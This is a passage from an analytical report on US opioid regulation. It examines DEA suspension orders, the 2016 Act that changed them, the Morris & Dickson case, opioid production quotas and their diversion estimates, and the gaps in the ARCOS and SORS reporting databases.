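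Faber's argument answers well the claim that the total volume was unreasonable in itself, which is how he understood the plaintiffs' theory. It is weaker against the claim that distributors should have stopped particular orders, because a few doctors can account for much of the supply even if most are honest. He also found no proof that opioids had been diverted while under the distributors' control (Varona, 2026, *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal*). Taken literally, that test would cover theft from a warehouse but not a shipment to a pharmacy that serves a pill mill, and it is hard to reconcile with the Fourth Circuit's reasoning on foreseeable diversion.

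### Too little punishment, or too much?

Critics of the distributors can point out that McKesson's first fine was too small to prevent a second round of violations, and that the national settlement came when fentanyl was already causing most opioid deaths. By then, many of the people who had approved the shipments had left those jobs.

The companies' defenders object that the companies delivered lawful medicines, prescribed by licensed doctors, within production quotas that DEA had set. DEA had also seen their monitoring programmes and had not objected to the design. In a statement to Legal Newsline, an AmerisourceBergen spokesperson described "a legal and ethical tightrope" between providing medicines and preventing diversion. Eric Alexander, a defence lawyer at Holland & Knight (2025), argued that public nuisance law is a poor fit for harm from products and that gaps in the proof of causation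 might still defeat Huntington's claim. Faber's second ruling supports Alexander's position, at least for now.

The point about quotas is weak because a national production limit doesn't determine how many tablets one pharmacy should get. The distributors have also won both judgments in Huntington, so it is misleading to say that the courts punished them there. Most of the money they have paid has been in settlements, which show how much risk they saw in going to trial but not whether a court would have found them liable.

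Larger penalties can also give distributors a financial reason to refuse legitimate orders. If a distributor earns $100 on an order and a mistake could bring a $100,000 penalty, a 0.1 percent chance of that penalty cancels the expected profit. The only financial reason left to ship is to keep the customer, and the distributor may decide that a small pharmacy with many pain patients isn't worth the risk.

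## Why did the regulator so rarely suspend a licence?

DEA can fine a registrant and leave it in business, but it can also impose a harsher penalty by suspending or revoking the registration. Cardinal Health was fined $34 million in 2008. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012), a company executive estimated that DEA's suspension of three Cardinal distribution centres in late 2007 had cost the company roughly $1 billion a year in sales. Lost sales are not the same as lost profit, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a distributor had more reason to fear a suspension than a fine.

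DEA seldom issued immediate suspension orders. It issued 59 in its busiest year, or about one for every 29,000 registrants, and six in fiscal year 2017.

### Getting a registration, and getting it back

DEA relied heavily on what doctors and pharmacies said about themselves when they applied. Applicants answer questions about past trouble with state licences and allegations of misconduct. Several investigators told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that if an applicant with a valid state licence reported no problems, DEA approved the application without checking with the state boards. One added that some of her colleagues didn't follow up even when an applicant admitted to a problem. A DEA official said that with 1.7 million registrants the agency could not tell who was lying unless it already had the disqualifying information.

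DEA also limited what its staff could look up. A 2011 policy from Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran its Office of Diversion Control, barred them from using either the FBI's criminal records database or DEA's own database of drug investigations to check the backgrounds of registrants' employees. Staff used a commercial database instead.

A corporation could avoid applying for a registration by buying another corporation that owned a pharmacy. The pharmacy's registration stayed valid, nobody had to notify DEA, and the new owner could use it to order oxycodone straight away.

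A doctor or company that lost a registration could also reapply the day after the revocation or surrender. To refuse, DEA had to start a new case, offer a hearing and prove that the applicant should not have a registration. A DEA lawyer told the inspector general about a field office that was "worn out" after spending years on the original revocation. In another case, a doctor who had lost his registration for serious misconduct moved to a different state, and the field office there gave him a new one although the first office objected.

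DEA also reinstated a dentist who had a felony conviction and a 25-year history of substance abuse, and who had surrendered his registration twice. An investigator wanted to contest the application, but DEA's lawyers declined because the misconduct was more than five years old. Letting people return to practice after treatment can be reasonable, but the inspector general recommended that staff at least see an applicant's full history and explain in writing what had changed.

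### Two kinds of order

DEA has two main ways to take away a registration. The first is an order to show cause, which starts revocation proceedings. The registrant may keep operating until the proceedings end. It has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, a DEA official who hears evidence and recommends an outcome. The DEA Administrator then makes the final decision, which the registrant can challenge in a federal appeals court.

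An immediate suspension order closes the business and offers a hearing only afterwards. DEA may issue one only if it finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". Under either order, the registrant can end the matter by surrendering the registration. DEA cannot impose fines in these proceedings (Mondaq, *DEA Reaches $19 Million Administrative Settlement for Controlled Substances Act Violations*), so it has to ask the Justice Department to seek them in court.

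The inspector general counted both kinds of order for ten fiscal years, each of which runs from October to September:

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Immediate suspensions averaged about 39 a year in the first half of the period and 9 in the second. Orders to show cause fell much less, from about 62 a year to 54. So DEA was still opening cases at nearly the old rate, but it rarely suspended the licence while a case was under way.

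The table leaves out voluntary surrenders, so it understates how many registrants DEA put out of business. Between 2013 and 2016, one field division that targeted pharmacies dispensing large numbers of pills obtained 134 surrenders and issued only 24 orders to show cause. Its manager said her superiors did not appreciate the effort, because headquarters judged field divisions by whether they completed a fixed yearly schedule of inspections, which did not include this operation.

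### Why suspensions fell after 2012

Immediate suspensions fell steeply after 2012, even outside Florida. A former head of the diversion office told the inspector general that Operation Pill Nation and a follow-up operation had inflated the earlier numbers. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 immediate suspensions from 2010 to 2012 and only one over the next five years. In the rest of the country, DEA issued about 26 orders a year in the first period and about 8 a year in the second, a drop of two thirds.

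DEA staff also pointed to a court case. On 2 February 2012 the agency suspended the registration of Cardinal's distribution centre in Lakeland, Florida, with immediate effect, over its oxycodone sales to four pharmacies, including the two CVS stores in Sanford whose registrations DEA later revoked. A federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the suspension the next day. At a hearing ten days later, he found that the order alone gave him too little information to decide whether DEA had acted reasonably, and told the agency to produce the evidence it had relied on.

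The evidence for the suspension was strong. Lakeland sent one of the Sanford stores nearly 138,000 doses of oxycodone a month, compared with an average of 5,347 for its other Florida pharmacies. A pharmacist at one of the two stores had told DEA that she limited how many oxycodone prescriptions she filled each day, to save enough for "real pain patients". On 29 February the judge let the suspension stand, but he agreed with Cardinal that one of DEA's figures was misleading. DEA had claimed in the suspension order that sales to the four pharmacies rose 803 percent from 2008 to 2009, but it had compared two months of 2008 with the whole of 2009.

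DEA won, but the case seems to have made it more cautious. The lawyer in charge of DEA's suspension cases told the Office of the Inspector General that the judge thought the agency was "cutting corners" and would never have blocked the order if he had seen all the evidence at the start. His account of the judge's view is second-hand, but he had defended the case for the Justice Department before joining DEA later that year. He said he kept the criticism in mind afterwards. A manager who had worked on the case said that immediate suspensions began to slow after it.

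Meeting the demand for more evidence takes time, and the longer DEA waits, the harder it is to argue that the danger is imminent. In Cardinal's case, DEA suspended the licence more than three months after it searched the Lakeland centre. The judge accepted the delay because the agency had been studying what it found.

Poor relations between DEA's lawyers and its investigators made it harder to suspend a licence. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the agency, called them historically "toxic". In March 2015 a team of investigators asked the lawyers to suspend a 62-year-old California doctor immediately. The team had photographs and text messages showing that he was giving opioids to three addicted patients in their twenties in exchange for sex. The lawyers replied that the file lacked the prescriptions and the patients' records, and that they would act once the team supplied them. The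 lawyers said they then heard nothing more for about 14 months. The doctor surrendered his registration in November 2016, twenty months after the request, and later went to prison.

The lawyers' objection about the missing prescriptions was reasonable, but it is hard to see why nobody collected them in all that time. In another case, an agent investigating a doctor linked to several fatal overdoses said the lawyers had lost the files he submitted and repeatedly asked him to send them again. Many investigators told the inspector general that they had become reluctant to bring cases to the lawyers. The DEA began reforms in 2016, including holding joint calls on new cases and assigning lawyers to particular field divisions.

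DEA's other explanations included poor training, a national decline in prescriptions and the need to avoid interfering with criminal investigations. It had also decided in 2011 and 2012 to concentrate on distributors and pharmacies, and cases against them take more work than cases against individual doctors. The decline in prescriptions was too gradual to explain a fall from 45 suspensions to 14 in a single year. The end of the Florida operations and the Cardinal case both fit that timing, but the counts aren't enough to separate their effects. The dispute between lawyers and investigators better explains why the numbers stayed low.

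### The 2016 Act

In April 2016 Congress changed the rules for both kinds of order with the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016*. Tom Marino, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, sponsored it in the House, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah led it in the Senate. Trade associations for distributors and chain pharmacies supported it. They argued that DEA punished companies under vague standards when it could have worked with them, and that patients lost access to medicines as a result. An earlier version had passed the House in 2014. The final bill passed the Senate on 17 March and the House on 12 April, both times without a recorded vote, and President Obama signed it a week later.

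Before the Act, the law did not define "imminent danger". To suspend a registration immediately, DEA must now show that the registrant has failed to maintain effective controls against diversion or to meet its other obligations. It must also show that, without an immediate suspension, there is "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that this failure will cause someone to die, be seriously injured or abuse a controlled drug.

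The hard part is showing that the threat is "immediate". Harm is not hard to establish, since abuse of a drug is enough and nobody has to have died. A pharmacy that sells oxycodone to dealers today clearly creates an immediate threat. A distributor is a step further from the harm, and the evidence against it is often shipping records from months or years earlier. Patterson told the inspector general that if the harm had occurred a year before investigators brought the case to DEA's lawyers, the agency could not meet the new test and would have to use an order to show cause. Otherwise, he thought, the Act only required investigators to hand over their evidence promptly.

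The Act's other main change applies only to orders to show cause. DEA must now tell the registrant that it may submit a corrective action plan, and must consider whether the plan justifies dropping or postponing the case. DEA can reject the plan, but submitting one gives a company another chance to argue for delay while it continues to operate.

The Act drew little public attention until October 2017, when The Washington Post and the CBS programme 60 Minutes published a joint investigation. Their main source was Rannazzisi, who had opposed the bill as head of the diversion office and left DEA in 2015. He accused the industry of using its influence in Congress to weaken the agency during an epidemic. The Post reported that the drug industry spent $102 million lobbying on this and other legislation from 2014 to 2016. Marino, then President Trump's nominee to lead federal drug policy, withdrew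 two days after the story appeared.

The investigation also drew attention to people who had moved from DEA to the industry. Linden Barber, a senior DEA lawyer who had helped run its early campaign against distributors, left in 2011 to represent drug companies and later joined Cardinal Health. A Justice Department official wrote in an internal e-mail that Barber had written the Marino bill. In 2016 the Post had found that drug companies or their law firms had hired at least 42 DEA officials over roughly a decade, most of them from the diversion office. Companies legitimately need people who understand the rules, but former officials also know how the agency builds its cases and where those cases are weak. Staff who hope to join a company later may also be reluctant to offend it.

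The sharpest legal criticism came from within DEA. John Mulrooney, its chief administrative law judge, and Katherine Legel wrote in the Marquette Law Review in 2017 that Congress could hardly have found a more effective way to end immediate suspensions of distributors and manufacturers, if that was its intent. They compared the corrective action plan to letting bank robbers return the money and promise to stop. Hatch replied that DEA and the Justice Department had agreed to the wording, and that neither they nor the White House had tried to stop the bill.

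The inspector general's counts show that the Act can't have caused the decline in immediate suspensions, which is an important point in its defenders' favour. The annual number had already fallen to 14, 8 and then 5 before the Act passed, and the largest drop came before even the 2014 version of the bill. The counts are little help in judging whether the Act prevented a recovery, because they cover only about 17 months under the new test. The inspector general concluded that there was not yet enough data to judge.

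Senator Claire McCaskill introduced a bill to repeal the Act soon after the investigation appeared, and more than forty state attorneys general urged Congress to repeal it. Congress did not, and federal courts still apply the 2016 definition. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Receives DEA Immediate Suspension of Registration* describes a case in which a judge decided that DEA had not shown an imminent danger from a pharmacy. But in *Gulf Med Pharmacy, Inc. v. Dhillon et al* (2020), a Florida court left a pharmacy's suspension in place, so the Act has not made immediate suspension impossible, at least for pharmacies.

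### Morris & Dickson

Since DEA had come to rely mainly on orders to show cause, how long those cases took mattered a great deal. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the agency took an average of 302 days after the judge's recommendation to make a final decision. In 2014 DEA set itself a limit of 180 days for this step. The average had fallen to 103 days by 2017, but that figure covers only four cases and excludes any still pending.

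DEA could move quickly. It suspended the registrations of the two CVS stores in Sanford in February 2012. Its judge recommended revocation on 8 June, according to the D.C. Circuit (2012), and the agency revoked both registrations that October.

The case against Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana company and the country's fourth-largest drug wholesaler, took far longer. DEA issued an order to show cause and an immediate suspension on 2 May 2018, over shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone since 2014. A federal court soon blocked the suspension and DEA withdrew it, but the revocation case continued. *It's (Apparently) Never Too Late*, an article from the law firm Quarles, reports that the judge in that case recommended revocation on 29 August 2019. DEA's Administrator, Anne Milgram, did not order revocation until May 2023, more than three and a half years later.

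Morris & Dickson kept shipping controlled drugs while DEA's final decision was pending. FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved* points out that no law sets a deadline for that decision. It also questions whether DEA could reasonably claim that the public interest required revocation after letting the company operate for so long. DEA's delay also gave the company a useful argument, since it could say that the violations were old and that it had since improved its monitoring.

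One possible reason for the delay was a conflict of interest. Louis Milione, a former head of DEA's diversion office, worked as a consultant for Morris & Dickson after leaving the agency, then returned in 2021 as its second-in-command. DEA said he had recused himself from the case. Culture Magazine's *DEA Allows Big Pharma Giant That Helped Fuel Opioid Crisis to Continue* reports that Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the long delay cast "grave suspicion" over the whole process. But Milione's return can't explain the nearly two years of delay before it, and there is no public evidence that he influenced the outcome.

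The revocation never took effect. The day after DEA served its decision, the company asked for a stay, then said it wanted at least 90 to 120 days to reopen settlement talks, according to DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Order* (2023). DEA postponed the effective date to 28 August. The company also went to a federal appeals court, which put the revocation on hold while the two sides negotiated. On 22 January 2024, both sides asked the court to dismiss the appeal, according to Quarles' *It's (Apparently) Never Too Late Part II*.

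Under the settlement DEA (2024) announced in February, Morris & Dickson admitted the wrongdoing Milgram had found and gave up one of its two registrations. It kept the other, forfeited $19 million and accepted stricter reporting for five years. The company's revenue was about $4 billion a year, according to PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* (2024), so the forfeiture was less than two days' revenue. It had also agreed in 2019 to pay the Justice Department $22 million in a separate civil case, according to Policy & Medicine's *Morris Dickson's Controlled Substance License Revoked* (2023).

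Morris & Dickson (2024) presented the outcome as recognition of five years of work on its compliance system. If the system had really improved, closing the company in 2024 would have disrupted its customers' supplies without preventing much diversion. That would not have been true in 2019. When a regulator takes years to decide, the punishment may no longer serve its purpose. Other distributors will also have noticed that the company kept a registration.

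### An agency without judges

In 2025 the hearings stopped altogether. DEA had three administrative law judges in January, but by the summer only Mulrooney was left, and he retired on 1 August. He had warned in DEA's *Notice to the Parties* (2025), issued in a case about marijuana, that the agency would then have no administrative law judge. *Oyez, Oyez, Oyez!* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that he also postponed all pending hearings indefinitely. Registrants facing only an order to show cause could keep operating while they waited for a hearing, but those under immediate suspension had to stay shut, even if DEA had made a mistake.

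In December 2025 the DEA immediately suspended the registration of SmartCareRx, a pharmacy in Orlando, alleging that it had dispensed hundreds of opioid prescriptions to about forty fictitious patients. The pharmacy asked for a hearing in January and also sued. In *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the DEA had probably acted unlawfully.

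The DEA had finished its investigation more than four months before the suspension and did not explain how the danger could still be imminent. It inferred that a pharmacy employee had sold drugs in a car park on 14 March 2025, but those drugs did not reach the pharmacy until 18 March. It would not name the supposedly fictitious patients, which made it hard for the pharmacy to show that they existed. It had also suspended the pharmacy's right to handle every controlled drug, although its allegations concerned only three.

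These are much the same faults that troubled the judge in the Cardinal case fourteen years earlier, and they have more to do with how DEA presented its evidence than with the 2016 definition. This time the agency did not fill the gaps when it had the chance. Three months after the suspension, it still had not scheduled a hearing. Its lawyers agreed in court that it had no judge to hold one, then learned several days later that the agency had recently appointed an acting judge.

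The court let SmartCareRx resume selling other controlled drugs but kept the suspension in force for the three drugs in DEA's allegations: oxycodone, hydromorphone and promethazine with codeine. DEA's regulations allow it to limit a suspension to particular drugs, so it could have issued a narrower order itself in December. Such an order does less harm to patients if DEA turns out to be wrong.

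## Why did a national production cap not limit supply?

Besides suspending individual registrants, DEA can limit a drug's total supply through the aggregate production quota, a national limit it sets each year. During the opioid boom, DEA kept raising that limit. By 2013, the quota for oxycodone was more than four times what it had been in 2002.

### How DEA sets the quota

By law, the quota has to cover the country's medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, lawful exports, and reserve stocks. DEA's *Proposed Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2025) lists what the agency must consider:

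- how much of the drug manufacturers disposed of, mainly by selling it, in the current year and the two before it
- the national trend in those disposals
- stocks, and whether they are growing
- expected demand, judged by how much of the drug companies ask to buy
- the extent of diversion
- information from the states and from federal health agencies
- anything else that affects need, such as a new medical use, a strike or a flood

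DEA compares the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) estimate of medical use with sales data it buys from IQVIA, a health data company, and with manufacturers' reports.

DEA then divides the total into manufacturing quotas for the ingredient and procurement quotas for the companies that buy it. Since 2024, DEA has granted most commercial procurement quotas for half a year at a time so that it can respond faster to shortages. DEA sets the national quota by weight, so a kilogram of oxycodone counts the same whether it goes into hospital medicines or into 30-milligram tablets for a pain clinic.

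### Oxycodone quotas since 2002

The oxycodone quotas up to 2018 come from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, and the 2026 figure comes from DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026).

| Year | Oxycodone quota (kilograms) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2014 | 149,375 |
| 2015 | 141,375 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
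| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |
| 2026 | 50,238 |
| 2027 (proposed) | about 49,800 |

The oxycodone quota rose by 346 percent between 2002 and 2013, or about 15 percent a year. The 2013 quota was enough for more than 5 billion 30-milligram tablets. DEA then trimmed it slightly for three years and made the first large cut in 2017. The inspector general puts that cut at 25 percent, although the office's own figures for oxycodone come to 27 percent.

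DEA proposed lowering the oxycodone quota by another 9 percent for 2020 (The Pharma Letter, *DEA proposes to cut the amount of five opioids made in USA*). It cut the quota by just over 6 percent for 2026 (Anson, 2026, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*), which implies a 2025 quota of roughly 53,500 kilograms. For 2027, DEA has proposed a cut of only 0.81 percent, open for public comment until 10 December 2026 (Anson, *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027*). The 2026 quota is two thirds below the peak but still 46 percent above the 2002 level.

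DEA knew about oxycodone diversion when the quota began its long rise, since it had drawn up its plan against OxyContin in 2001. It also had the legal power to hold the quota down, because its regulations already let the head of the agency consider "any relevant factor". Chuck Rosenberg, its acting head, relied on those regulations to make the 2017 cut. Neither Congress nor DEA had changed the quota rules by then, so DEA could have made a similar cut years earlier.

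### How diverted tablets raise the next quota

Quotas rose with diversion because the DEA estimated need largely from past sales and prescriptions. Courthouse News' *DEA Pushes 20 Percent Reduction in Opioid Manufacturing* lists prescriptions dispensed and manufacturers' forecasts among the agency's data. When a pharmacy fills a pill mill's prescription, both the prescription and the sale add to the DEA's estimate of need.

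In a hypothetical example, patients need 90 units of a drug every year, and diversion starts at 10 units and grows by 30 percent a year. The regulator sets each year's quota at the previous year's sales plus 10 percent for growth and reserves.

| Year | Medical need | Diverted | Total sales | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 13.0 | 103.0 | 110.0 |
| 3 | 90 | 16.9 | 106.9 | 113.3 |
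| 4 | 90 | 22.0 | 112.0 | 117.6 |
| 5 | 90 | 28.6 | 118.6 | 123.2 |

Diversion nearly triples and makes up 24 percent of sales by the fifth year, yet sales never reach the quota. The regulator follows its method correctly throughout, raising the quota because it sees a growing market.

DEA's actual method uses more inputs than this, and FDA's estimate is supposed to reflect medical use. But FDA also has to rely on what doctors prescribe, which increased between 2002 and 2013. An estimate of use can't distinguish patients who needed the drug from those who sold it.

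The same method lowers the quota when prescribing falls. DEA cited lower demand as one reason for its proposed 20 percent cut in opioid production for 2018, and FDA expects the use of Schedule II opioids to fall by another 9.68 percent in 2027. Anson, who writes for a news site for pain patients, rightly objects that use is not the same as need, because a patient whose doctor stops prescribing is still in pain. Sales understate need in that case, but they overstate it when many customers are dealers.

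### The rule and the Act of 2018

In March 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions told DEA to consider changing its quota regulations. The new rule, which took effect that August, explicitly added the extent of diversion to the factors DEA weighs. The old wording already allowed DEA to consider diversion, as Rosenberg's cut had shown, so the rule mainly made diversion harder to ignore.

The SUPPORT Act, which Congress passed that October, went further for five opioids: fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and hydromorphone. DEA must estimate how much of each is diverted, considering reliable information on overdose deaths, abuse and the effect on public health. It must then make "appropriate quota reductions" from the quota it would otherwise have set, but Congress left the size of those reductions to DEA. The Act also lets DEA set quotas for particular dosage forms, such as injections,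 where that would help prevent a shortage, overproduction or diversion.

### How DEA estimates diversion

For the 2026 quotas, DEA asked the states for data from their prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs). It counted people who had received one of the five opioids under any of three conditions:

- They got opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days.
- Their dose exceeded 240 morphine milligram equivalents a day.
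- They paid entirely in cash, without using insurance.

DEA worked out what share of the population met at least one of these conditions, projected that share to 2026 and multiplied it by forecast national sales. Then it added the thefts and losses that registrants had reported:

diversion = (flagged share × forecast sales) + thefts and losses

For oxycodone this gave

302.8 + 44.0 = 346.8 kilograms,

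or about 0.7 percent of the 2026 quota. The estimate for hydrocodone was about 0.5 percent of its quota, and for the other three drugs it was about 0.1 percent or less. The oxycodone quota fell by more than 3,200 kilograms from 2025 to 2026, so even a full deduction for diversion could explain only about a tenth of that cut.

The estimates may be so small partly because of an error in the method. DEA describes the flagged share as a percentage of the whole population, but most people get no oxycodone in a given year. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 receive it and five of them meet one of the conditions. Those five are 0.5 percent of the population but 10 percent of the patients. If DEA multiplies total sales by 0.5 percent, it credits them with a twentieth of what they would receive at an average dose. The states had also sent DEA the quantities dispensed on flagged prescriptions, and using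 those would have avoided the problem.

Another apparent error would have the opposite effect. DEA says its data came from 31 states and three territories with about 112 million people in total, but the ten largest of those states alone have about 116 million, by recent census estimates. If DEA divided the number of flagged people by too small a population, the flagged share came out too high.

The three conditions may also be a poor guide to diversion. Members of the public told DEA that some people see several prescribers because a doctor retires, or pay cash because they have lost their insurance. DEA replied that in its experience such cases were too few to matter much. The conditions also miss a patient who gets a moderate dose from one doctor, has insurance and sells the tablets. If Rastegar is right that people who divert opioids usually have a single prescriber, that is a large gap.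 The true amount could therefore be well above or below DEA's figure.

### What a lower cap would have done

The DEA's defenders can point out that it has to prevent diversion while ensuring an adequate supply for patients. Before 2013, doctors were writing the prescriptions, and the Federation of State Medical Boards had encouraged them to treat pain with opioids. If the DEA, a law enforcement agency, had overruled doctors by limiting production, it would have had to defend that decision to patients who couldn't get the drug.

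A lower cap also reduces the supply to both patients and dealers. In the fifth year of the invented example, a regulator who knew the true medical need of 90 units would add 10 percent and set the quota at 99, but customers want 118.6. If pharmacies run out at random, everyone gets about five sixths of what they want. Patients get 75 of the 90 units they need, and about 24 units are still diverted. Patients would get even less if dealers tried more pharmacies or paid more.

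Regulators also cannot use a national quota to identify a suspicious pharmacy, because one pharmacy's purchases are too small a share of it. If every dose was 30 milligrams, Cardinal shipped about 50 kilograms of oxycodone a year to one of the CVS stores in Sanford, or 0.03 percent of the 2013 quota.

Still, these problems don't justify letting the quota more than quadruple. A smaller total would have left less for pill mills to buy. The shortage would also have pushed distributors and pharmacies to choose between customers, though they might have chosen badly. With ample supplies, they had little need to choose.

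### Did the later cuts cause shortages?

Hospitals have warned for years that cutting opioid quotas would worsen shortages of injectable opioids. The American Hospital Association (AHA) raised this concern about the 2020 cuts, and Premier (2025), a company that buys supplies for hospitals, raised it about the 2026 proposal. Both represent buyers who want more supply, so their warnings alone are not strong evidence. DEA replied in January 2026 that injectables use less than 5 percent of the relevant quotas and that the 2026 opioid quotas were sufficient for all legitimate needs.

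By November, DEA had changed course on hydromorphone, an opioid that hospitals inject for severe pain. Manufacturers had asked for a higher quota because injections were running short, and DEA raised the 2026 quota with immediate effect. It also proposed a 2027 quota 20.8 percent higher. Anson reports that a 142 percent rise in exports had contributed to the shortage. The shortage is the best evidence that an opioid quota can restrict supply to patients, although it isn't clear how much of it the earlier limit caused.

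DEA has also raised quotas for stimulants, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In September 2023, after FDA reported a shortage of methylphenidate, DEA increased that year's quota from 41,800 to 53,283 kilograms (Dresden Enterprise's *DEA Increases Production Quota to Manufacture Medication to Treat Attention Deficit Disorder*, 2023). The quotas it raised in November 2026 included those for methylphenidate and amphetamine (PolicyRisk's *DEA Caps 2026 Drug Production*). But manufacturers attributed the stimulant shortages of 2025 to reasons including higher demand, quality problems, a lack of active ingredients and their own business decisions. Of these, only higher demand and the lack of ingredients could easily involve a quota.

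The evidence is weaker for oxycodone tablets. DEA received 5,044 comments on its 2026 proposal, many from patients who had gone from pharmacy to pharmacy to fill a prescription and blamed the quotas. But in January 2026, FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Some commenters pointed to the thresholds that distributors had tightened since the national opioid settlement. A pharmacy that has reached its threshold may have no tablets even when the national supply is ample, and raising the production quota would not help.

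Late quotas can also reduce production. The final quotas are due by 1 December, but DEA published those for 2026 on 5 January. Manufacturers may need up to six months to adjust their schedules, so a company that learns its share late may produce too little even when the national total is more than enough.

### "DEA allowed it"

Distributors have used the quotas to defend themselves. After the inspector general published his review in 2019, their trade association, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, said the review confirmed their concerns about DEA, whose earlier leaders had "consistently raised production quotas for opioids" (Chain Drug Review's *HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*). The fuller argument is that distributors shipped only what DEA had allowed companies to make.

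DEA approved the national volume of opioids year after year, and it had better information on the whole market than any one distributor. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims the volume was unlawful in itself. But it doesn't excuse particular orders, and distributors' liability depends largely on those orders.

The quota also depended on the distributors more than they implied. DEA based it partly on manufacturers' sales, and manufacturers sold largely to distributors. When a distributor filled a pill mill pharmacy's orders and then bought more tablets to replace its stock, it added to the sales figures that DEA used to set the next year's quota.

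## Who looked at the records of drug shipments?

DEA could not identify a suspicious pharmacy from the national quota, but it also held sales records detailed enough to do so. Distributors that ship oxycodone to a pharmacy must report the sale to DEA's ARCOS database. DEA staff told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that ARCOS was their main data tool for detecting diversion. Through it, the agency had figures for pharmacies such as Sav-Rite in Kermit years before Congress or the press did.

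### What ARCOS contains

An ARCOS entry identifies the seller, the buyer, the drug, the quantity and the date. Manufacturers and distributors file these entries, as do reverse distributors, which collect unwanted drugs from registrants and return or destroy them. About 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is nearly 200,000 a day, so DEA can't check them without software.

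When DEA standardised the reports in the late 1970s, it concentrated on the most dangerous drugs. ARCOS therefore leaves out part of Schedule III and nearly all of Schedules IV and V. The inspector general counted as many as nine opioid compounds missing from ARCOS, sold under more than 20 brands. One is tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners, in their 2016 report, said they had detected in 949 people who died of overdoses.

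ARCOS also omits alprazolam and the muscle relaxant carisoprodol, which make up the "trinity" when combined with an opioid. A DEA analyst could see how much oxycodone a pharmacy bought, but not whether it was also buying the other two drugs. One official told the inspector general that the agency was "missing the cocktails".

The database records only completed transactions. If a distributor refuses an order, ARCOS has no trace of the pharmacy's attempt to place it.

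### A year behind

Companies had to report their sales and purchases to ARCOS every quarter, and some had permission to report monthly. DEA headquarters used the data to compile packages of leads for its investigators, but it waited until it had a full year's reports from every company. An official in charge of this work said he could not prepare the 2017 packages until sometime in 2018. Problems that emerged in 2018 would not show up until 2019.

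At the rate McKesson was supplying Sav-Rite in 2007, a one-year delay would let through about 3.5 million doses of hydrocodone.

The inspector general blames the delay on the mixture of monthly and quarterly reports, but that explains only a few months of it. By late spring, DEA should have had everyone's figures for January to March and could have compared pharmacies then. Each quarter, DEA did use an algorithm to compare large purchases in an area with the area's population. GAO found no other regular automated screening of transactions.

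Field offices could search ARCOS for the biggest buyers in their area, and in 2018 they asked headquarters for about 800 analyses. Roughly 60 percent of these requests were for a report that compared a company's stated purchases and sales with what its trading partners had reported. This comparison is a good way to find missing tablets, but it is much less useful against a pill mill's pharmacy, because the records will still match if a distributor ships a million tablets there and reports them all correctly.

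### Eight companies out of 1,400

Distributors and manufacturers must also report suspicious orders to DEA. In 2008 DEA created a database, SORS, for these reports. In August 2017, SORS held reports from only eight of the about 1,400 companies required to file them.

All eight companies had signed agreements with DEA after earlier violations, and those agreements required them to report to headquarters. The regulation required everyone else to notify the local field office, and DEA had no procedure for getting the field offices' reports into SORS. The agreements lasted five years at most, and as they expired, fewer companies had to report to headquarters. Only one still had to when the inspector general's staff interviewed the official who oversaw this work.

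The inspector general then asked for the reports sent to the field offices. Headquarters said the offices were required to keep them. Staff at several offices had never heard of this requirement and could not find the reports. They also had no access to SORS until 2017, and one manager called the database a "joke". GAO later learned that some offices kept suspicious order reports on paper in accordion folders.

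Even a report that reached the right investigator might be of little use, because the regulation didn't require companies to explain why an order was suspicious. The investigator might not be able to tell whether a pharmacy had tripled its purchases overnight or gone one tablet over a threshold.

This makes it more plausible that, as McKesson claimed, local offices didn't want its lists of excessive orders. But the reports were also DEA's main evidence in its large cases, which often depended on showing that a company had failed to file them. An agency will struggle to notice that a company has stopped sending reports if it can't find the ones it has received.

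### Four distributors, one pharmacy

A distributor knows only about its own shipments. Suppose a pharmacy buys oxycodone from four distributors, and each has set a threshold of 10,000 tablets a month for that pharmacy.

| Distributor | Monthly threshold | Tablets shipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| D | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | none | 32,000 |

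Each distributor sees only its own sales to the customer, which are well within its limit, so none of them sees the total of 32,000 tablets, more than three times what any of them would have allowed. Even a distributor with an excellent monitoring system could ship the order.

SORS wouldn't have helped even if every company had used it, because none of the four had anything to report. ARCOS would have contained the total, but only after the drugs had shipped, and the DEA might not have looked at it until the following year.

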